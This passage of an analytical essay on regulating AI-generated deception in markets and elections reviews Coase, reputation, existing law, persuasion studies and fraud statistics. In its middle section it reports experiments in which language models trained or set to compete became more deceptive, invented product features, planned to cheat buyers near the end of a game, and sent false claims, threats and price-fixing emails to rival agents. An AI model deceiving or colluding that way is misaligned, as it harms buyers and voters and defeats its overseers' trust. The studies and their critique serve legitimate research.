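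Opponents of regulation often cite Coase, but his argument can also support regulation. In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas*, Coase (1974) argued that most people held inconsistent views. They trusted governments to regulate goods but thought them incompetent and badly motivated when they regulated speech. They also thought that consumers needed protection in shops but could choose wisely between political opinions. Coase saw no fundamental difference between the two markets. In both, he wrote, producers have some reasons to be honest and some to lie, consumers know only part of what they need to know, and regulators usually mean well but are often incompetent and open to pressure from special interests.

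He blamed the inconsistency on the self-interest of intellectuals, who make their living from ideas. Newspapers defended their own freedom but rarely objected when governments regulated broadcasters, who competed with them for advertising. In Britain they supported the monopoly of the BBC, which in its early years could not broadcast news before 7 p.m. Similarly, a large advertiser might support an expensive AI labelling rule because its smaller rivals would struggle to comply.

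Coase wanted governments to take the same approach to the markets for goods and ideas, though the resulting rules might differ. He thought the tests economists usually apply would make a stronger case for intervention in the market for ideas. People who spread a harmful idea don't pay for the damage, voters are no better at judging economic policy than at choosing food, and politicians' speeches are full of misleading statements. Yet people would reject a "Federal Political Commission" modelled on the FTC without considering it.

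Coase ended with three choices. If governments are as bad at regulating ideas as people believe, they should regulate goods less. If they are as good at regulating goods as people believe, they should regulate ideas more. If the truth lies in between, they should regulate goods less and perhaps ideas more. An opponent of deepfake laws who cites Coase therefore has to explain why the FTC should be allowed to punish the false silicone claim. A supporter who points to the FTC's work on advertising has to explain why similar officials could be trusted to judge claims about candidates.

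Coase was more pessimistic about regulation in practice. In a 1997 interview with *Reason*, *Looking for Results*, he recalled that almost all the studies of regulation he had published as editor of *The Journal of Law and Economics* found bad results, and he couldn't remember a good regulation. But he did not conclude that all regulation fails. He suspected that the government had grown so large that it did any additional task badly, and that a smaller one might do some things well. His examples were transport, agriculture and zoning, which are poor evidence of how well officials can police lies.

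Labelling rules and identity checks don't require officials to judge whether a message is true. Rice accepts some duties of this kind, and would let governments require platforms to disclose how their algorithms work and to give researchers access to data. But a partisan prosecutor could still enforce labelling rules only against political opponents.

### Reputation and correction

Sellers often have a reason to be honest without any new law. Suppose an established brand earns $800,000 a year from silicone watch cases and could earn $1.6 million by secretly switching to plastic, but its customers would leave for good if they found out. If the company discounts future profits at 10 per cent a year, the honest business is worth $8 million. Switching is more profitable only if the chance of being found out is below 10 per cent a year.

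Buyers can feel the difference between plastic and silicone, so reputation should work well here. It works less well for claims that buyers can't check even after using a product. This may help explain why a brand as well known as Dannon exaggerated the health benefits of its yogurt.

Reputation barely restrains a seller who plans to close after a year. That seller can double the year's profit by lying and loses nothing when customers later find out. AI can also help a new shop fake a reputation by writing hundreds of reviews from invented customers.

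News outlets are in much the same position as established brands. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that most trusted outlets would not survive being caught using AI to mislead people, because they depend on their audience's confidence. But they acknowledge that producers of misinformation face no comparable constraint, and therefore expect cheaper, faster production of convincing material to help those producers more than it helps reliable publishers.

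Political candidates and consultants have reputations to protect. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to limit their legal and reputational risks by making their use of AI obvious or by using it to promote someone. The supporter who posted the hospital video anonymously has no such worry, and even a named candidate may lose few votes over a lie that loyal supporters enjoy.

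Other people can also correct a false message after it appears. R Street Institute's *AI and Elections* criticises states for requiring labels instead of encouraging people to answer false content with the truth. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* provides some experimental support for this view. In two experiments with 1,223 people, a misleading article written by AI affected participants' reasoning. Warning them about AI sources beforehand made them trust AI less in general but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence, and disclaimers didn't help either. Debunking the article did reduce its influence, and debunking combined with the earlier warning eliminated it.

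However, a correction helps only people who see it in time. Suppose 10,000 voters believe the hospital video. If a correction reaches 4,000 of them before the vote and convinces three-quarters of those, 7,000 still believe it. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* points out that people often encounter AI-generated images in moments of uncertainty, before verified information is available.

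Rice hopes that competition between platforms will help, because users who keep seeing false content can go elsewhere. R Street Institute also favours checks by users on sites such as X and Reddit, and would regulate only where there is a clear market failure or potential harm. But it cites Caplan's point that people can enjoy holding false beliefs, and notes that they may reject corrections for the same reason. If so, a platform could gain users by showing them more falsehoods.

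Platforms can also set their own rules. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged them to renew the election-safety commitments they made in 2024, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026). Voluntary commitments are quick to adopt and easy to change, but a platform can drop them when they become expensive.

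AI itself might help people check claims. In 2026 the Brennan Center tested the major chatbots by posing as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots disputed every theory, even after repeated questioning. They often praised the questioner's patriotism while presenting contrary evidence, which he thought was more convincing than a blunt correction.

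In the same tests, half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. All the chatbots were also bad at recognising AI-generated images, including some they had made themselves. In a separate test before Scotland's election in May 2026, chatbots got 34 per cent of election questions wrong, according to Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge*.

Chatbots would probably be least useful for something like the hospital video. The conspiracy theories the Brennan Center examined were old and familiar, and people had already investigated them, but four days before a county election, a chatbot may find no reporting on the video. A shopper could ask a chatbot to compare the watch-case listing with the manufacturer's website, but that wouldn't help if both descriptions were false.

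### Laws that already apply

Opponents of AI-specific rules would rather enforce existing laws against deceptive advertising and defamation. A false claim that a plastic case is silicone is deceptive whether a person or an AI system wrote it, and a lie about a candidate can be defamatory in any medium. In the Integrity Institute's *Don't Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, an elections specialist argues that AI tools mainly make old harms easier to cause, and that using one to create content isn't harmful in itself.

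*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, has the best examples for the case against new rules. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary that January, a robocall in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice told people not to vote. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Rules against such calls had existed for years, and the FCC fined the man responsible $6 million.

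A rule that covers only AI can miss a lot of deception. In one video, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Another used actors to accuse Kamala Harris falsely of involvement in a hit-and-run. The News Literacy Project, an education group, found that such "cheap fakes", made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content among the false claims it recorded about the 2024 US election.

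Such a rule can also burden people who deceive nobody. A candidate in California with laryngitis openly used an AI copy of his own voice to speak to voters. A broad labelling law would give him more paperwork and do nothing about the edited Gandhi speech.

Laws about a particular technology may also go out of date quickly. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told The American Prospect that lawmakers would be "addressing yesterday's problems". Kapoor and Narayanan describe a 1912 bill in Congress that would have made it a crime to edit photographs without the subject's consent. The bill, which died in the Senate, would have banned much harmless retouching without restricting other ways of lying.

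R Street Institute also cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that complying with heavy regulation could cost so much that some AI developers would leave the market. Users would then have fewer models to choose from, and there would be less competition to build good tools for checking content.

Careful drafting can answer some of these objections. New York's law on synthetic performers exempts AI translation, and Louisiana's labelling law applies only if a reasonable person would take the message for an authentic record. A legislature could go further and cover any realistic fake recording, however it was made. That would still be a new rule, so objecting to rules that single out AI doesn't mean objecting to all new rules.

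Technology can also be a good reason for a new law. In 1991 Congress restricted calls that used artificial or recorded voices, because machines had made nuisance calls very cheap. Those restrictions singled out a technology and later allowed the FCC to act against AI voices without waiting for Congress.

Opponents of new rules have a stronger argument in the watch case, where the FTC can already act, than in the case of the hospital video, which existing law addresses too late or not at all. General American fraud and defamation laws also don't require video generators to mark their output, although a mark could help investigators enforce those laws.

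Kapoor and Narayanan limit their argument to political misinformation. Their data included four scams that used fake videos of politicians, but they set these aside as a different problem. They accept that more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing, so their conclusions have little bearing on deceptive selling.

### Fears about AI misinformation

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears of a flood of AI-generated false content were overblown. Many commentators voiced such fears in the year after ChatGPT's release. The paper examined the worries that AI would produce more misinformation, better misinformation, and misinformation tailored to each person.

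They argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. The internet already offers plenty, but most people see little of it, and those who want it can easily find it. Increasing the supply doesn't give people more time to read it.

They also doubted that higher quality would matter much, since Photoshop had long made convincing fakes possible and AI could improve reliable news too. They estimated that AI would shift the balance towards misinformation only if it increased the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content, because people consume so much more reliable content. For someone who reads 99 reliable articles for every false one, a 10 per cent increase in reliable reading adds about ten articles. Reading of false articles would have to grow almost elevenfold to add as many.

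They pointed out that AI makes a personalised message cheaper to write but not to deliver. The models of 2023 also had little information about individual users. This part of their case is the most outdated, because chatbots now store details about their users.

Kapoor and Narayanan checked similar predictions against the 2024 elections. They examined all 78 uses of AI in *Wired* magazine's database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

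Their data may leave out the most successful deceptions, because nobody can record a fake that goes undetected. They acknowledge that entries may be missing, though another list covering a slightly longer period had only 133. The price of a single fake can also be misleading. At $300 each, 1,000 different videos would cost $300,000 to make by hand and far less with AI, though the sender would still have to get people to watch them.

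Low average exposure is also less reassuring in a small election, because a video that almost nobody in the country sees could still reach most voters in one county. And some lies work without changing anyone's preferences or loyalties. A shopper may already want a silicone case, and a voter who receives the wrong polling date only has to believe it. As evidence that mass persuasion is difficult, Simon and Altay cite research in which a 1 per cent increase in advertising spending raised sales by only about 0.1 per cent, but that finding applies less to lies of this kind.

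In 2025 Simon and Altay pointed out that the predicted disaster had not happened in the previous year's elections. They warned that broad rules could restrict legitimate speech, and that constant alarm could make people doubt honest election results. But they didn't oppose all regulation, and they conceded that overreacting to AI might, on average, do less harm than underreacting.

Newer experiments suggest that AI can persuade voters much better than ordinary advertising, which weakens one argument against new rules. Before the 2024 US election, researchers had more than 2,300 Americans talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. A pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in earlier elections, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*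 (2026). In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. A commentary on the research, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, notes that about a third of the effect remained a month later.

Persuading a voter isn't the same as deceiving one, and the chatbots mostly relied on politeness and evidence. In the opinion article *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon also pointed out that a separate study by the UK's AI Security Institute paid people to talk to the AI, while most voters aren't paid to do so. He still thought AI was nowhere near swinging elections, and worried more that governments and the media would lose people's trust by using it carelessly. But he noted that some of the most persuasive models in that study were among the least accurate.

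Cost may not protect voters from chatbot persuasion for long. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research that put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. Traditional methods were still easier to scale up, because a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

Opinion is divided on how much AI threatens elections. The UK's AISI considers widespread concerns about chatbots and elections "somewhat exaggerated", but warns that AI is becoming more persuasive. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) caution against mistaking the relative calm of 2024 for stability. The R Street Institute opposes mandatory labels, but wrote before the 2026 midterms that better tools raised concerns that serious harm could come that year. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied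 thousands of deepfakes, said the potential damage to elections "very much risks being supercharged" (The Express Tribune, 2026).

Rice concludes that misinformation has had no measurable effect on democratic outcomes. Much of the election research behind this conclusion concerns 2016, before AI could generate convincing videos from a text prompt.

*Generative Propaganda* also challenges the sceptics' explanation for the calm of 2024. The sceptics emphasised the limits of quality, cost and distribution, but the paper's interviews and other evidence point to social context and to creators' fear of legal consequences and damage to their reputations. If fear of the law helped to keep deceptive deepfakes rare, their rarity is partly evidence that legal rules work.

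## Does competition for an audience make AI systems deceive?

A company that trains an AI system to win over buyers or voters could end up with a dishonest system, even though nobody there wants one, if false messages win more sales or votes than honest ones. If buyers and voters reward honesty, the same training should produce an honest system, which weakens the case that the market fails.

El and Zou designed their October 2025 experiment to find out which of these happens. In 2026 they presented their paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The paper's headline figures make the problem look larger and better established than its detailed results do.

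### Training models to win over an audience

El and Zou trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Both are very small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article.

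GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 characters. One published example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item, and each character commented on them and chose one. In "rejection fine-tuning", the model learned to imitate the message most characters chose. In "text feedback", it also learned to predict the characters' comments.

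Each trained model then competed against its untrained version. The "excess win rate" is the share of contests the trained model won, minus the 50 per cent it would win if the two were equally good. A score of +6.26 means it won 56.26 per cent of the time.

A larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the test messages for deception. It flagged sales messages for unfair or deceptive practices, and it counted election and social media messages as disinformation if they contained a number that was not in the source. The table gives the share of messages it flagged, with excess win rates in brackets.

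| Task and model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+0.08) | 1.27% (+0.52) |
| Sales, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6.26) | 2.60% (+5.93) |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+2.41) | 7.23% (+3.04) |
| Elections, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+4.16) | 6.41% (+4.87) |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+5.44) | 4.79% (+7.51) |
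| Social media, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (+2.82) | 5.53% (+2.43) |

El and Zou report in their abstract a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing and a 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation. The marketing figure is for Llama, whose share of deceptive sales pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, or about three more in every thousand. The disinformation figure is for Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about 31 more in every thousand.

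GPT-4o also checked for populist language, such as "take back", and for encouragement of unsafe or illegal acts. Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of two models and five measures. The largest increase in percentage points was in Qwen's populist language, from 26.7 to 30.0 per cent of campaign statements, but a populist statement is not necessarily deceptive.

Llama's social media posts were the exception. Disinformation fell after both kinds of training, even though the trained models won more often. A model can therefore become both more popular and more accurate, at least by this measure.

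Two of the abstract's three comparisons also combine results from different training runs. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, when deception rose by only 5.7 per cent. The deception figure comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the 4.9 per cent gain in votes comes from Llama after text feedback, while the increases of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. The social media figures all come from the same run.

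### How reliable are the increases?

GPT-4o checked every set of messages three times because its answers varied. For Llama's sales pitches, it flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the 1,024 pitches before training, and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback. The 14.0 per cent rise therefore comes entirely from one check, in which the count went from 18 to 28. El and Zou report a standard deviation of 4.2 per cent for this result, but that covers only the variation among the checks after training. The standard deviation before training was 19.7 per cent.

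Chance alone could easily produce a difference of three or four flagged pitches between two batches of 1,024. It would very rarely produce a rise as large as the one in Qwen's flagged social media posts, from 17 to 49. The election increases, of 13 to 16 statements each, are less clear, and chance could explain any one of them.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won again, usually by a wider margin. But with each training method counted separately, harm rose in 13 of 20 comparisons, compared with 18 of 20 for the first audience. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

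Deceptive sales pitches increased again with this audience. Llama's rate rose from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent after text feedback, and all three checks after training gave a higher rate than any check before it. This is better evidence than the 14.0 per cent figure in the abstract.

People also checked GPT-4o's judgments, but on only 20 messages for each measure. For sales, GPT-4o flagged eight of the ten pitches that people considered deceptive and none of the ten they considered honest. Ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a serious problem with false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 100, a check of ten would probably find no errors, yet about ten of the 23 pitches flagged before training would be false alarms. Training might then appear to increase deception just because it made honest pitches sound pushier and GPT-4o wrongly flagged more of them.

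The definition of disinformation is another weakness. It would include a post that added a correct population figure from memory if the figure was not in the article, but would exclude a post falsely stating that a candidate had promised to close the county hospital, because that post contains no number.

### Did the false claims win the contests?

The abstract makes deception look more effective than it was, because it measures success and harm in different ways. Llama's win rate after text feedback rose by 5.93 percentage points, while its rate of deceptive pitches rose by 0.32 points. Even if each additional deceptive pitch won every contest instead of half of them, that would add only 0.16 points to the win rate, less than 3 per cent of the gain. By the same calculation, disinformation could account for at most about a fifth of the gain for Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation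 rose most.

Qwen's sales pitches are even harder to reconcile with the idea that deception helps a model win. After training, they were 40 to 57 per cent more likely to be deceptive, but their win rate barely changed. Any extra training might have made the model less careful. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would be a good way to check, but El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones.

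The researchers also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Participants saw two descriptions of the same product, one from the original model and one from the model trained with text feedback, and said which would make them more likely to buy it. They chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 answers, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. The statistical test treated the answers as independent, although they came from only 38 people.

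This is good evidence that simulated buyers can predict which pitch people will like, but it does not show that people like false pitches. The test used 49 products, and at a deception rate of 2.6 per cent only one or two of the trained model's descriptions would have been deceptive, so people must have preferred most of them for other reasons. Nobody in the test spent money or received a product, so nobody could discover that a claim was false.

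The extra deception in this experiment therefore looks more like a side effect of training than the reason the models won. It can still harm buyers, and a company that measures only sales may never notice it. But the company would lose few sales by removing it, so even a small expected payment for the harm might make checking for deception worthwhile.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

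*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from a much larger study with real people. In experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. GPT-4o then used web searches to check 466,769 of the models' factual claims and rated 81 per cent of them as accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

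Models were most persuasive when told to give people plenty of facts and evidence. This instruction was 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling a model to be as persuasive as possible, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With this instruction, 62 per cent of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies.

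Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used that reply. On open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

Researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16.0 per cent inaccurate. A voter would therefore hear six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

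But the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, models that made more claims persuaded more people, but for a given number of claims, more false ones gave no detectable advantage. The most likely explanation is that models make more mistakes when they try to produce as many facts as possible.

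Hackenburg and colleagues used one training method that closely resembled rejection fine-tuning, in which models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.9 points, and persuasion did not clearly change. El and Zou found the opposite in most of their cases. Some of the conversations may have come from larger models that knew more, so the smaller models could have learned accuracy along with style. Even so, training on successful messages does not always make a model less truthful.

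When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same training, the larger ones were more accurate, so more capable models might escape the trade-off by knowing more facts. But the companies' own training could outweigh this advantage. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

The trade-off would matter more for models that are better at persuasion. Tests in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that newer models are more persuasive than actual campaign advertisements, whereas earlier models were about as persuasive as the advertisements.

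### When people can catch a lie

Competition can reward honesty only if people notice some of the lies. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied this with a ten-question quiz. Either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Human persuaders earned money for succeeding, and quiz takers for answering correctly.

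| Help during the quiz | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 70.2% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| A person, arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person, arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude was better than the human persuaders at leading people to both right and wrong answers. Its false arguments lowered scores by 15.1 points, slightly more than its true ones raised them. But 70 per cent of answers were right without any help, so the false arguments had far more answers to change. Allowing for this, the true arguments had an advantage, though the false ones still worked quite often. On balance, true arguments corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong, and false arguments turned wrong about 22 per cent of those that would have been right.

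Claude also became less convincing as the quiz went on, but only when it argued for wrong answers, where its success fell by about 1.6 points per question. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent before. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with another model, DeepSeek v3, but not with human persuaders.

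An AI system that deals with the same people repeatedly therefore has some reason to be honest, but the supporter who posts the hospital video needs people to believe it only once.

### Newer models in simulated markets

In the quiz, researchers told Claude when to deceive. In 2026, other researchers had newer models compete and checked whether they made false claims without being told to.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had four models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) write listings for products from real catalogues. Each model received its rivals' listings but only part of its own product's record. The researchers counted an added feature as invented if the full record did not support it.

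When models were told both to be honest and to compete, they invented 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added. Yang and colleagues tried six ways of asking for honesty, and none worked reliably for every model. They also varied how many sellers offered the same product. The models invented almost no features when a seller had something distinctive, but far more when many sellers offered the same thing. This is the most direct evidence that competition itself can increase false claims.

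The rates are probably higher than in an ordinary shop, because withholding part of the record makes a model more likely to guess. Some "invented" features may also have been true but missing from the catalogue. Still, when simulated AI buyers were given an honest listing and one with a single invented feature that they could not check, they chose the false listing at least 80 per cent of the time.

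Yang and colleagues then lowered sellers' ratings, and so their sales, when buyers complained more than usual. This alone barely reduced the number of invented features. The rate fell sharply, to 20 per cent for Llama and 16 per cent for Gemma, only when the researchers also gave the model a short note after each fall in its rating, asking it to reconsider what it had done, and kept that lesson in its memory. A general reminder to reflect, given at the same times, had almost no effect. A shopkeeper who loses customers can usually work out why, but a company that lets an AI system run its listings may have to make sure the system does so too.

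In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both sellers and buyers. A seller made $4 from an honest high-quality product, $1 from an honest low-quality one, and $6 from a low-quality one described as high-quality. The buyer of a falsely described product lost $4. With customer ratings as the only safeguard, about 46 of 357 sales, or 13 per cent, were of falsely described products. When the researchers asked the sellers for their plans, every plan involved cheating near the end, when a bad rating would no longer matter.

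In another version, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, much like Van Alstyne's truth warranty. False descriptions fell to about 14 of 462 sales, or 3 per cent, and sellers' total profits rose by about a third because buyers bought more. But when sellers received messages that a price war was under way, false sales were about as common with deposits as without them, although each version was run only five times and the results varied a lot.

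Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, had tested a similar scheme with AI sellers and human buyers. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers turned to deceptive advertising when only ratings restrained them, and deposits reduced the deception. The two experiments are not independent tests of the idea, because Van Alstyne helped run the one with human buyers and Mehta worked on both.

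*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Nobody told them to deceive or trained them to win. Of the 2,583 emails they sent each other, 12.6 per cent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. False claims made up about two-thirds of these cases. The overall rate ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 per cent across models, and models that ran better businesses were neither more nor less honest.

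It is less clear that competition caused the false claims. Most were about past payments or deliveries, which a model could have recalled incorrectly. Li and colleagues' main check of summaries of the models' reasoning found no signs of intent in 131 emails with false claims. Models whose revenue was falling were not detectably more dishonest, and dishonesty became less common as the year went on. But the odds of a model sending a dishonest email were 65 per cent higher after it had received one, so one dishonest seller might make others more dishonest. All of these emails went to rival businesses, and messages to customers could be different.

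### What a field test would have to show

A better test would use real buyers spending their own money and the models that companies use now. Researchers would randomly assign products to four versions of the same model. The first would have no extra training. The second would learn from randomly chosen messages, to reveal any damage that training does by itself. The third would learn from the messages that sold most, and the fourth from sales minus refunds and complaints. The researchers would also have to check every claim against the actual product.

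The test would need about 36,000 listings for each version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false claims from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. About 500 per version would give it the same chance of detecting a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent.

The market-failure case would be much stronger if the model trained on sales made more false claims than the one trained on random messages, and if those claims still raised profits after refunds, bad reviews and lost customers. If refunds and reviews made the false claims unprofitable, competition would discourage much of the deception that supporters of new rules want the law to prevent. Reputation restrains some sellers more than others, so the test should include both new shops and established brands, and both products that buyers can judge after using them and products they can't.

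Researchers could test whether competing for votes makes a model less truthful by training it on voters' responses to accurate messages, having it write new ones, and checking those for false claims without sending them. This would not show whether the false messages would win more votes, and sending them to voters just to find out would be unethical.

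## How large is the harm, and who bears it?

If competition makes AI systems only slightly less honest, the extra false messages could still do a great deal of harm, or they could do very little. The best statistics cover money that people report losing to fraud. Most of that loss isn't strictly an externality, because the victim was a party to the deal. Hardly anyone measures the losses that fall on outsiders, such as honest rivals, people governed by the winner of an election, and anyone who needs others to believe a genuine recording.

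### Money

Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, up from $16.6 billion in 2024, according to the annual report of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. About 22,000 of the complaints involved AI, and these accounted for about $893 million, or about 4 per cent, of the losses. They include scams that don't involve advertising, such as phone calls in a relative's cloned voice.

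Some of these losses begin with an advertisement. The New York Times reported in 2024 that Steve Beauchamp, an 82-year-old retiree, lost more than $690,000 after he saw a deepfake of Elon Musk promoting an investment.

The 4 per cent could be too low, because victims often can't tell that AI was involved. Someone who bought from a fake shop may never learn that AI wrote the product descriptions. But the figure could also overstate what AI added, because many of these scams would have worked without AI. If scammers could have taken 80 per cent of the $893 million with messages they wrote themselves, AI increased losses by only about $179 million.

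The total is uncertain because much fraud goes unreported. Keith Anderson, an economist at the FTC, found that fewer than 5 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Americans reported losing $10 billion to fraud in 2023, but the FTC estimated that they may have lost as much as $158 billion once unreported losses are included. The true figure depends heavily on how many people with very large losses don't report them.

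Fraud statistics also leave out most ordinary deceptive advertising. A buyer who pays $20 for a plastic watch case worth $6 has lost $14 and probably won't report it to the FBI. No official figure measures how much people overpay because of false product claims, let alone those written by AI.

Victims in the United States recover little. In 2024 the FBI's complaint centre helped freeze about $562 million, roughly 3 per cent of the losses reported that year. American banks generally have to refund payments that a thief makes without the customer's permission, but not payments that the customer was tricked into making.

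Since Britain changed its rule in October 2024, banks and other payment firms there have had to refund most people who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sender's and the recipient's firms split the cost. In the first three months, victims got back 86 per cent of the money the rule covered. The firms probably pass some of this cost on to customers who had nothing to do with the scam. Refunds therefore turn part of a private loss into an external one, though they also give the firms a reason to stop suspicious transfers.

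The external losses from false product claims could exceed the losses of the people deceived. Suppose 1,000 buyers each overpay $14 for a plastic watch case, for a total loss of $14,000. Other shoppers hear about it and stop trusting descriptions, so honest sellers lose 5,000 sales of genuine silicone cases. In the earlier example, each genuine case was worth $8 more to its buyer than it cost to make, so the lost sales cost another $40,000.

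An economist would also treat the two amounts differently. The $14,000 is mostly a transfer from buyers to the dishonest seller, however unfair, while nobody gets the $40,000 lost from trade that never took place. Fraud statistics include only the transfer, so even a perfect count of victims' losses would not show how badly the market had failed.

### Votes

The best count of AI in American political advertising comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertisements. The project published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated it in September in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) gives the mid-October figures. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated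 ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a higher total from the journalism institute Poynter.

| Date in 2026 | Advertisements identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million |
| 12 November | Not given | $187 million |

These figures count known uses of AI, not deception. The Wesleyan researchers include any advertisement they know to contain AI-made or AI-enhanced material, so one with an AI-drawn sunrise over a wheat field counts the same as one that puts invented words in an opponent's mouth. They find advertisements through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. They miss many, because AI can be hard to spot and most of the advertisements they did identify carried no disclaimer.

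Such spending has grown enormously since the 2024 election cycle, when the Wesleyan researchers identified less than $50,000 of it, as Greenwood notes. Some of the growth may reflect closer searching, since they described their May count as a new line of analysis. Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the tracking firm AdImpact put all campaign advertising at more than $10 billion in October, so even the $187 million is less than 2 per cent of the total.

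Republican candidates and groups supplied most of the money and paid for 81 per cent of the advertisements in the October count. Deck gives 90 per cent for Republican-affiliated groups, which may be a share of spending rather than of advertisements. If so, it would match the $169 million that Republicans and their allies spent, according to *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere* (Wright, 2026).

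Senders and their donors paid all of this money, so it isn't a cost to the public. The total shows how much campaigns thought the advertisements were worth. A fake that a supporter posts for free, like the hospital video, adds nothing to the total but may do more damage than a $1 million advertisement.

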